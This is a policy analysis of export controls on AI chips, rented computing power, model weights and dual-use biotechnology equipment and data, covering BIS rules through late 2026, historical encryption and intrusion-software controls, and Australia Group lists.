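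Another advantage of TPP is that officials can add it up across chips. The volume limit for the H200 uses such a total, as does the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which is 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 TPP per chip, which matches the calculation above. These totals come closer to measuring what BIS is worried about than a limit on single chips does.

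The case for a simple measure is therefore strong, but TPP alone is too simple. BIS seems to agree, since it has added memory bandwidth to its rules on the H20 and the H200. The laboratory tests show that officials can check a few more numbers without judging how well a chip runs a particular model. Manufacturers could design around each added limit too, so BIS would still have to revise the thresholds regularly.

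It may also have to revise them for the reason that undermined MTOPS. In 2023, BIS excluded non-data-centre chips so that the entry would not cover more and more of them, but the exclusion applies only below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, which is also above the EU's general threshold. Officials could raise the limit for gaming cards, but some buyers would then put those cards in data centres.

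## Controlling rented computing power and model weights

A company in Shanghai can train an AI model on chips in Tokyo without the chips entering China. It can also download a finished model. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in under ten minutes.

Legislators wrote export law mainly for shipments. It covers model weights more easily than rented computing power, because American and European rules already treat sending controlled software or technology electronically as an export. A customer who rents computing power receives only the results of their own calculations, and for years BIS held that providing this service was not an export.

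### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and people in other countries soon had copies. Federal investigators investigated whether he had exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The controls did not cover printed books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy, scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a newer version.

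Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge decided that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A panel of appeal judges also ruled for him in May 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

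Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence to post the same code online. In April 2000 another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. However, the court accepted that the government may restrict code because of what the code does, if the government's interest is strong enough, and sent the case back to the lower court.

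Neither case produced a final ruling on the controls. In January 2000 the government let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified officials. Good encryption was already on sale abroad, and American software companies had lobbied hard against rules that lost them customers. Bernstein's case ended in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

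These cases would help someone who wanted to publish model weights, but probably less than they helped Bernstein. People read source code to learn how a program works, but they learn little from reading billions of numbers, so a court might see a weights file as closer to a machine than to an essay.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to restrict spyware by adding controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions.

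The members listed the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't list the software itself, because anyone who took an infected laptop abroad would then have been exporting a controlled item.

Security researchers use the same techniques to defend computers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often sends the maker working code that exploits it, and the maker may be in another country. Companies also hire testers to break into the companies' networks. BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never adopted that version.

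Wassenaar's members had a fairly clear target, a small group of spyware companies, but their technical description also covered the people trying to stop those companies. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose security flaws or respond to attacks. The revised American controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

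In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three levels of treatment:

- 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips under a licence exception;
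- arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial;
- most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, which BIS set at about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

Only ten of the EU's 27 member states were among the 18 partner countries. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but an American company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and the partner countries.

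The rule also created the first export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much training would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40% of their peak speed. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using American technology.

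BIS exempted open-weight models from the control, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in requiring a licence to export a model when anyone can download a better one. A foreign company could therefore narrow the control by releasing a strong open-weight model, and Chinese companies have since released several. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that people saw Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between open and proprietary systems.

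A threshold based on training also becomes outdated as companies build larger clusters and developers get the same performance from less computing. Larger clusters push more ordinary commercial models over the threshold, while efficient models can stay below it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and reported results comparable to those of leading closed models at the time. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. Officials can raise the threshold to exempt ordinary models, but the efficient ones would remain uncovered.

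BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries. The rule's text, including 4E091, stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, although Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) had called the announcement a formal rescission.

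### What governs model weights now

No entry on the American control list now covers model weights as such. Weights that a developer has published are outside the EAR, like other published technology and software. Unpublished weights in the United States are subject to the EAR but are normally classified as EAR99.

An American company can therefore usually send its weights to a partner in France or India without a licence. In principle it could also send them to a Chinese company, as long as that company is not on the Entity List and the exporter knows of no prohibited use. Prohibited uses include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and work for certain military intelligence services. Americans also need a licence to support such uses, even when they export nothing. In May 2025, as Crowell & Moring noted, BIS warned that this requirement could apply to people who help train AI models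 for companies from arms-embargoed countries.

In 2014 BIS advised that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export of that software, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). By the same reasoning, someone in Beijing who uses an American chatbot has not received its model weights.

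Developers of closed models have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, and these reasons probably restrain transfers more than the law does. But if a developer decides to sell or publish its weights, BIS can do little to stop it without writing a new control.

### The remote-access rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the November 2026 rule that removed 4E091, introduced a control on chips that data centres use to serve certain foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these "Super Intelligence" chips and explains in a footnote that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, substituted this term for "artificial intelligence". The term has no technical meaning here, and the rule covers ordinary AI chips under 3A090 and the computers that contain them.

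The main provision requires a licence to supply these chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 consists of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China.

The threshold of roughly 750 H100s corresponds to only about one megawatt of power, whereas in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 newer chips, exceed the threshold.

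The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice the new threshold, at 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s. But that allowance counted chips shipped to a buyer over a year, while the new threshold counts the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use. A Japanese data centre with 50,000 H100s and no such customers therefore doesn't need a licence under this provision.

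Suppose a data centre rents out 600 H100s to a Chinese company. That comes to about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If it rents out another 200, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, even though it imported the chips lawfully and hasn't moved them. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.

The operator can't avoid this by putting the extra 200 chips in South Korea if the two sites share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it either, because the usual de minimis exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply.

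According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from another country that uses the computing power to train or supply models for a Chinese company, so the Chinese company cannot simply rent through someone else.

Because a supplier might claim not to know who rents the chips, BIS expects it to get information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese or other covered owners have a direct or indirect stake in any customer. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough of it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.

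BIS exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, so a Chinese online shop could use it to rank its shoes but not to run a chatbot that sells them.

BIS will review licence applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling the same chips directly to a Chinese company, where there is a presumption of denial for any chip more powerful than the H200 class.

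Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies have 90 days (until 17 February 2027) to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Officials will judge applications case by case, considering the country's export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. The Commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

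The United Arab Emirates gets better terms, which build on a July 2026 rule that favoured it. Holland & Knight reported that transactions involving only certain preapproved organisations are exempt. Other applications have a presumption of approval.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS used to treat the provision of computing power as outside the EAR. It reasoned in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* pointed out that the controls on Americans who support weapons programmes were little help, since they require knowledge of such a use and do not cover foreign data centres.

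The new rule avoids the 2009 opinion by requiring a licence for the chips instead of the service. This seems fairly secure for new shipments, because BIS has long controlled exports according to how the buyer will use an item, and renting it to a Chinese company is a use.

BIS's authority over chips already abroad is less certain. The EAR define a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, which gives BIS a reasonable argument that it has this authority. But if a provider transfers a chip by taking on a new customer, BIS is in practice regulating the service, which it had said it had no authority to do.

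BIS's legal case is weakest for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect, because the operators may not have shipped anything or changed how they use their chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS has not identified which prohibition a licence for these existing services would lift. BIS can still pressure the operators by restricting their future chip purchases.

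Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, Representative Lawler's bill to let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS had supported the bill, and Latham & Watkins quote Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, as saying BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access. This is awkward for BIS but not decisive, because Congress often considers bills to clarify existing powers, and one senator's description does not settle what an earlier law means.

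The bill would also do more than the rule. Because BIS had to rely on a law about exports, it can attach conditions to chips that leave the country but not to chips that stay in American data centres. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies away from American computing power, but they can still rent it in the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* noted.

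The most contentious part of the rule is BIS's interpretation of an existing licence requirement. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS now maintains that this wording always covered some rentals, including any in which such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

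This older control has no minimum size. If a data centre has 200 H100s and a Chinese company rents 150 of them, the rented chips total about 2.4 million TPP, but the company uses 75% of the data centre's capacity. On BIS's reading, whoever supplied those chips for that customer after the 2023 rule took effect needed a licence.

The phrase can mean that, since a chip bought to serve one customer is in some sense bought for that customer. But few people seem to have read it that way. As late as March 2026 Latham & Watkins wrote that the controls generally did not prevent remote access, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". BIS's own conduct also counts against that reading, since it asked for comments in the 2023 rule on how to deal with cloud services and later supported a bill to give it power over them.

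In June 2026 BIS confirmed that a related requirement for companies from D:5 countries remained in effect despite its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes that guidance as covering items "destined for" those companies, which may not include chips they rent elsewhere.

The courts may not settle these questions soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, or contest a penalty after receiving one. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which would help the company. But data-centre operators need licences and chips, so few are likely to want to challenge BIS.

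### The reasons for the rule and the first responses

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation, just as they could with their own chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard.

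The argument is sound for training, because the location of the chips doesn't affect the resulting model. But the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, which nobody can do once the chip is in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that can't rent also have more reason to buy from Huawei or from smugglers. Under a policy of selling with conditions, rental would be one of the easier things to allow.

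The threshold also permits substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, and a company just below 12 million TPP could repeat that run in about five months. Training the largest models would be impractical, since 10^26 operations would take the company more than ten years.

The government was divided over the rule. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This affects applicants because BIS now has to run a licensing system that other departments designed.

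Suppliers reacted quickly. Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, had told customers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia that shipments had stopped. Banks suspended a planned $500 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore company that was going to supply computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A cloud company executive complained that nobody had explained how to apply for a licence, although the 90 days had already begun.

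Garcia Herrero (2026) argues in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese companies. Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times thought officials had rushed the rule, and pointed to several drafting errors. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the threshold or define "significant volume", but existing providers have to apply for licences in the meantime.

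## Controls on biotechnology

Some biological items are much easier to define than AI chips. A control list can name the Ebola virus, and a laboratory either has it or doesn't. Equipment is harder to define because vaccine plants use many of the machines that a weapons programme would need, but officials can at least identify those machines. In January 2025 BIS extended controls to two kinds of laboratory instrument, mainly because they produce data that can train AI models. These instruments are much less directly connected to weapons, and the data and the models are even harder to describe on a control list.

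### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise not to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins of types or in amounts that they can't justify for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention contains no list of banned items, so a vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria that would be illegal in a weapons plant.

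The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, so it still applies when scientists invent new methods. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the convention covers synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA that people make rather than take from an organism) and requires its members to control them. But customs officers can't tell what a machine will be used for by inspecting it, so governments also need lists of controlled items.

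Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone acquire them. Article X, which developing countries often cite, commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes and to avoid hampering each other's economic development. Article X protects trade such as the sale of a fermenter to a vaccine plant, but knowingly selling the same fermenter to a weapons programme would violate Article III. The convention has no inspectors to establish how a buyer will use the equipment, so each exporting government decides for itself.

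The Australia Group, whose members agree on the lists of controlled biological items, claims to respect both articles. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) quotes its guidelines, under which members should not impede trade or cooperation "that could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons or terrorism. This promise is narrow because almost any fermenter could contribute to a weapon. The group's better defence is that exports requiring a licence can still be approved, and that exporters are more willing to sell sensitive equipment when someone has checked the buyer.

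### How the Australia Group works

The group began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war revealed that materials and equipment for them had come from several Western countries. It had 15 members and dealt only with chemical weapons. Members added biological weapons in 1991, and later added equipment and measures against terrorists. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, and it maintains five lists:

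- chemicals for making chemical weapons;
- chemical manufacturing equipment;
- biological equipment;
- human and animal pathogens and toxins;
- plant pathogens.

The Australia Group is the only one of the four multilateral export control regimes without Russia. That probably helps explain why, as Brockmann found, its members have been the most consistent in agreeing changes to their control lists. They can also adopt a change between meetings if no member objects by a deadline. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, if one member has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical one.

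The group still meets no more than twice a year and decides by consensus. Brockmann adds that members may hesitate to control a new technology while the characteristics they would use to define it are changing. If they act too early, they may choose the wrong parameter, but if they wait, laboratories everywhere may already have the equipment.

Countries outside the Australia Group can adopt its rules unilaterally. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015, according to the Australia Group (2026).

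### Pathogens, toxins and genetic elements

A list of names is precise, but it doesn't cover close relatives until they are added. Saxitoxin, a nerve poison from marine algae, was on the list well before neosaxitoxin, which causes similar symptoms. Australia Group members agreed to add neosaxitoxin only at a 2023 meeting, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) explains. A name can also be too broad. At the same meeting, members narrowed "botulinum toxins" to "botulinum neurotoxins" because other botulinum toxins are less dangerous.

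Genetic elements, such as genes and other pieces of DNA or RNA, cause more trouble. The American entry is 1C353, and UCCS's *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms*, a university guide, reproduces its main tests:

- For a listed virus, the entry covers any gene specific to that virus.
- For a listed bacterium or fungus, it covers a specific gene only if the gene or its products are a significant hazard to health, or could create or increase the ability to cause disease.
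- For a listed toxin, it covers any genetic element that codes for the toxin or one of its sub-units.

The test for viral genes is easy to apply because an exporter can check it against a database, but it also covers genes that are harmless by themselves. The test for bacteria and fungi matches the actual danger more closely. However, the exporter must judge what a gene does, and biologists don't know what many genes do, so two competent scientists could classify the same gene differently.

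The Australia Group has moved further towards controlling genetic sequences by their function. Its wording for viruses used to refer only to the risk from the genetic sequence itself. According to the Federal Register, members clarified in March 2022 that the controls also cover what cells make from that sequence.

Hazardous biological functions are hard to define by sequence because different genetic sequences can code for the same protein, and proteins with different sequences can do similar things. A list of controlled sequences will therefore miss some dangerous ones, while a rule based on function requires a scientific judgement about each item. Total processing performance (TPP) is a similarly imperfect measure of what a chip can do, but two exporters using the same data sheet should calculate the same number.

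### Production equipment

The entries for production equipment are the closest biological counterpart to the chip thresholds, and in some ways they work better. Growing large amounts of a pathogen without infecting workers requires closed vessels, filters and sealed cabinets of roughly known kinds, so officials can base a threshold, such as the 20 litres for fermenters, on those requirements.

Manufacturers can change how they build a machine without changing what it does. The entry for centrifugal separators, which separate cells from liquid, used to describe machines made of polished stainless steel or titanium that an operator could sterilise with steam. Drug companies then began buying single-use separators, in which every part that touches the product is disposable. These machines did much the same job but didn't fit the description. In 2024, members extended the entry to cover them,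 keeping the minimum flow rate of 100 litres per hour.

Officials should probably define controlled machines by what they can do rather than what they are made of. The entry for fermenters does this by covering any type that meets the performance conditions, including disposable ones.

Buyers can also stay below a size limit by ordering several small machines. The group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) therefore suggests that governments make industry aware of fermenters under 20 litres, especially when a customer orders several or wants to combine them. This is only advice and relies on manufacturers to notice such orders, but it avoids requiring a licence for every small fermenter in a university teaching laboratory.

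### DNA and RNA synthesizers

Researchers use DNA synthesizers, which the control lists call nucleic acid synthesizers, to make genes for vaccines, crops and basic experiments. The Australia Group's members agreed in 2017 to control some of these machines, and WorldECR (2018) reported the following April that the United States had added them to entry 2B352, which also covers fermenters.

By November 2022, the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covered automated machines designed to make continuous chains of DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5% in a single run. In July 2025, members agreed to update their lists "in response to emerging threats" (Australia Group, 2025). The list published that October lowered the threshold to 500 bases and removed the error-rate criterion.

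The error rate was a poor parameter. The text didn't specify whether it meant 5% of the bases or 5% of the finished chains, and the difference is large for a long chain. The error rate can also depend on the sequence and on how well the operator runs the machine. Length is simpler, although it is debatable whether "designed" covers a machine that can make longer chains than its manufacturer advertises.

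Officials have usually loosened controls on computers as ordinary machines became faster, but they tightened the threshold for DNA synthesizers as the technology improved. They can do so because genes stay the same length, so a DNA chain long enough to be dangerous in 2017 is still long enough in 2026, whereas a computer that gave an army an advantage in 1996 is now obsolete. The disadvantage is that the control covers more ordinary laboratory equipment as synthesizers improve.

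The European Union adopted the new threshold in the November 2026 version of Annex I, as the National Law Review reported. It is unclear whether the United States has done the same. BIS's December 2024 rule implemented decisions only up to that year's plenary meeting, and the agency doesn't seem to have published a similar rule since.

If the American entry still has the old threshold, a German company needs a licence to sell China a machine that makes 1,000-base chains, but an American company could sell the same machine without one under that entry. Differences like this are common after the Australia Group changes one of its lists, because each member has to amend its own law.

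### Software for synthesizers

In November 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed controlling software for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers if the software can design and build working genetic elements. The Australia Group added this software to its control list in May 2021, and BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2021) created a U.S. entry for it, 2D352, that October.

Some commenters on the proposal thought the definition was too broad and wanted other countries to adopt the control. BIS replied that the control applied only to software designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers, and that every Australia Group member would adopt it, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Imposes New Export Restrictions On Software For Biological Equipment* (2021).

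BIS was right that the entry is narrow. It doesn't cover a program that designs proteins on an ordinary computer and has no connection to a controlled machine. The Australia Group also exempts software in the public domain and off-the-shelf software that users can install without much help. Tying the definition to a particular machine makes it workable but leaves out most of the software that now matters in biological design.

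### Ordering DNA instead of buying a machine

Many laboratories don't own a synthesizer, so they send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. If the customer is abroad, the company is exporting DNA and has to check the control-list entry for genetic elements. The threshold for synthesizers doesn't apply because no machine leaves the country.

Companies can also screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer is abroad. A screening standard from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, was due to change on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the change would require companies to look for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those that resemble something on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued its promised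 guidance on how to do this.

The new standard is better in principle because it is based on the hazard. But it has the same problem as the test for bacterial genes, and a company that handles thousands of orders needs a method it can automate.

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA without placing an order, so no outside company screens the sequence. This is a good reason to control the machines as well. But a sale from one American company to another is not an export, so export controls can't replace rules on who may own a synthesizer or which sequences its built-in software should block.

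### Peptide synthesizers

Peptides are chains of amino acids, the units of proteins. In 2024 the Australia Group's members agreed to control automated machines that can make at least 1 millimole of peptide. A millimole is a fixed number of molecules, which for tirzepatide, a peptide drug for diabetes and weight loss, weighs nearly five grams. BIS added these machines to entry 2B352 in December 2024, and the EU followed in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025).

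BIS explained that newer peptide synthesisers worked faster and could make longer chains, including some of more than 100 amino acids. Most of the protein toxins on its list are at least that long. BIS's reason for the control is therefore partly about length, but the threshold is based only on the quantity a machine can make. A machine that makes large amounts of a short peptide drug needs a licence, even if it cannot make any of the longer toxins.

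Quantity does have practical advantages. An exporter can calculate it from the size of a machine's reaction vessels, without estimating the longest chain the machine could make under ideal conditions. If a machine makes several peptides at once, the exporter adds the vessels together, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control by dividing the capacity among many small vessels. Performance density is meant to prevent a similar workaround with chips.

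Companies told BIS in 2022 that the control would hurt American technological leadership and do little to stop biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). BIS received only five comments that year, and none when it published the detailed proposal in 2023. The complaint was also weaker because the other members had agreed to the control, so companies in Germany or Japan would face it too. BIS expected about 40 licence applications a year.

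### Flow cytometers and mass spectrometers

The few American controls on biotechnology dealt with chemical and biological weapons until 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, when BIS created an entry with a different purpose. Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Expands Controls On Biotech Software In Final Rule* (2021) had predicted that later controls might be imposed for other reasons.

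The new entry, ECCN 3A069, covers two kinds of instrument. A flow cytometer passes cells through a laser beam, usually one at a time, and records the light that comes off each cell. Researchers attach coloured markers to the cells to measure many features at once. The entry covers cytometers and cell sorters that have at least 26 detectors or channels, as well as those specially designed for spectral analysis, which records a broad range of colours for each cell instead of a separate band for each marker.

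The other kind is a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. The entry covers those that first separate the molecules by liquid chromatography and are specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, the study of whole proteins. Most laboratories use the "bottom-up" method, which cuts proteins into pieces before measuring them. A related entry, 3E069, covers the know-how for developing or making both kinds of instrument.

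The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025) gave a new reason for controlling certain laboratory instruments. The instruments generate large amounts of high-quality biological data, which a hostile country could use to train AI systems for military purposes. The purposes BIS named were human performance enhancement, links between brains and machines, synthetic materials inspired by biology "and possibly biological weapons".

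Every other control in this section concerns something that could help make, handle or spread a biological agent. BIS instead argues for controlling cytometers because their measurements can train AI models, which may then help someone develop something with a military use. BIS is thus applying the reasoning behind the chip controls to biology, by restricting an input to AI because AI could be useful to an army.

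The licensing policy also resembles the one for chips. BIS applies a presumption of denial to China, Russia and several other countries. Exports to many friendly countries need no licence, and a licence exception covers shipments to many others. An ordinary Chinese vaccine company can expect officials to judge an application for a fermenter on its merits, but an application for one of these cytometers faces a presumption of denial. BIS is therefore stricter about the instrument with the weaker connection to biological weapons, which makes sense only if it aims to do more than prevent such weapons.

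The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) argument has some force, because AI models in biology need large, consistent datasets and laboratories with better instruments can produce them faster. In *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), BIS added that "evidence suggests" certain countries are trying to exploit these techniques for military advantage, but it didn't describe the evidence or name the countries.

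It is also unclear how much these two instruments matter. AlphaFold, the best-known AI system for predicting protein structures, was trained largely on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that anyone can download. DNA sequencers produce huge amounts of biological data too, but 3A069 doesn't cover them. BIS would need to show that data from cytometers and top-down mass spectrometers are especially valuable for military AI, or that China couldn't get similar data in another way.

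### How well the new entry is defined

An exporter can count a cytometer's detectors, so this part of the definition is clear. It is also harder to get around than a limit on the speed of a single chip, because two cytometers with 20 detectors each can measure more cells but can't together measure 40 features of the same cell at once, as one larger machine could. But a manufacturer could sell a model with 25 detectors, and BIS did not explain why it chose 26.

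The definition of the mass spectrometers depends on whether the manufacturer specially designed the instrument for whole proteins, and it includes no numerical criterion. A good general-purpose instrument can often measure both whole proteins and protein fragments, so two instruments with similar abilities could have different classifications because of how their makers developed them.

BIS excluded cytometers and mass spectrometers that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices, along with listed devices that don't need its prior clearance. Hospitals use cytometers to diagnose leukaemia and monitor people with HIV, and the exclusion exempts much of that trade from the control. Exporters can easily check whether it applies, but it depends on the product's legal status in the United States, not on who buys it. A Chinese hospital needs a licence to buy a research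 model, while this entry wouldn't require one for a military laboratory to buy an authorised medical model, although a control on the user might. Medical authorisation also doesn't make an instrument's data less useful for training AI.

BIS estimated that the control, 3A069, would lead to about 1,170 more licences a year, roughly 29 times its estimate for peptide synthesizers. The other members of the Australia Group had not agreed to it either, and neither kind of instrument was on the group's October 2025 equipment list. Sony, in Japan, also makes spectral cytometers. Companies objected that the peptide control would hurt American firms without stopping the buyer, and that objection is therefore stronger here.

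BIS had asked for comments twice before it controlled peptide synthesizers, but it put 3A069 into effect on the day of publication and accepted comments afterwards, until 17 March 2025. This type of rule, an interim final rule, binds exporters while the agency decides whether to change it. BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The Trump administration quickly abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in the same week, but seems to have left 3A069 unchanged.

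### Biological data

Entries 3A069 and 3E069 cover the instrument and the know-how for making it, but not the data it produces, even if the danger comes from the data. A laboratory in Boston can measure a million cells with a controlled cytometer and send the results to Shanghai without a licence under either entry. As with rented chips, the customer gets the benefit of the machine without receiving it.

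Another American rule covers some of this gap. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted transactions that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people linked to them, access to bulk genetic data about Americans. The restrictions apply to human genomic data on more than 100 people and to some other kinds of data, such as large-scale measurements of people's proteins, on more than 1,000. The rule has several exemptions, including one for federally funded research.

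These limits are easy to apply, since a company usually knows how many people are in its database. But the Justice Department wrote them to protect information about Americans, which foreign governments might use for spying or blackmail as well as for AI. They don't cover data about people in other countries, mice or bacteria, any of which could help train a biological model.

A broader control on biological data would be hard to write because the number of records is a poor measure of a dataset's usefulness. A small set of careful measurements may be more useful than a large, messy one. Officials could instead restrict data about listed pathogens, a narrower target more clearly connected to weapons. But researchers abroad need much of the same information to track outbreaks and design vaccines, and a great deal of it is already public.

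### Biological AI models

No entry on the US export control list covers biological AI models as such. The entry for synthesizer software applies only to software for particular machines, and BIS has removed 4E091, the short-lived entry for model weights. That leaves the end-use controls, which depend on knowing the customer's plans.

Even while it existed, 4E091 would not have covered the leading biological models. Evo 2, released in February 2025 by the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases of DNA. Training it took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold in 4E091. Its weights are public, so it would have been exempt even above the threshold.

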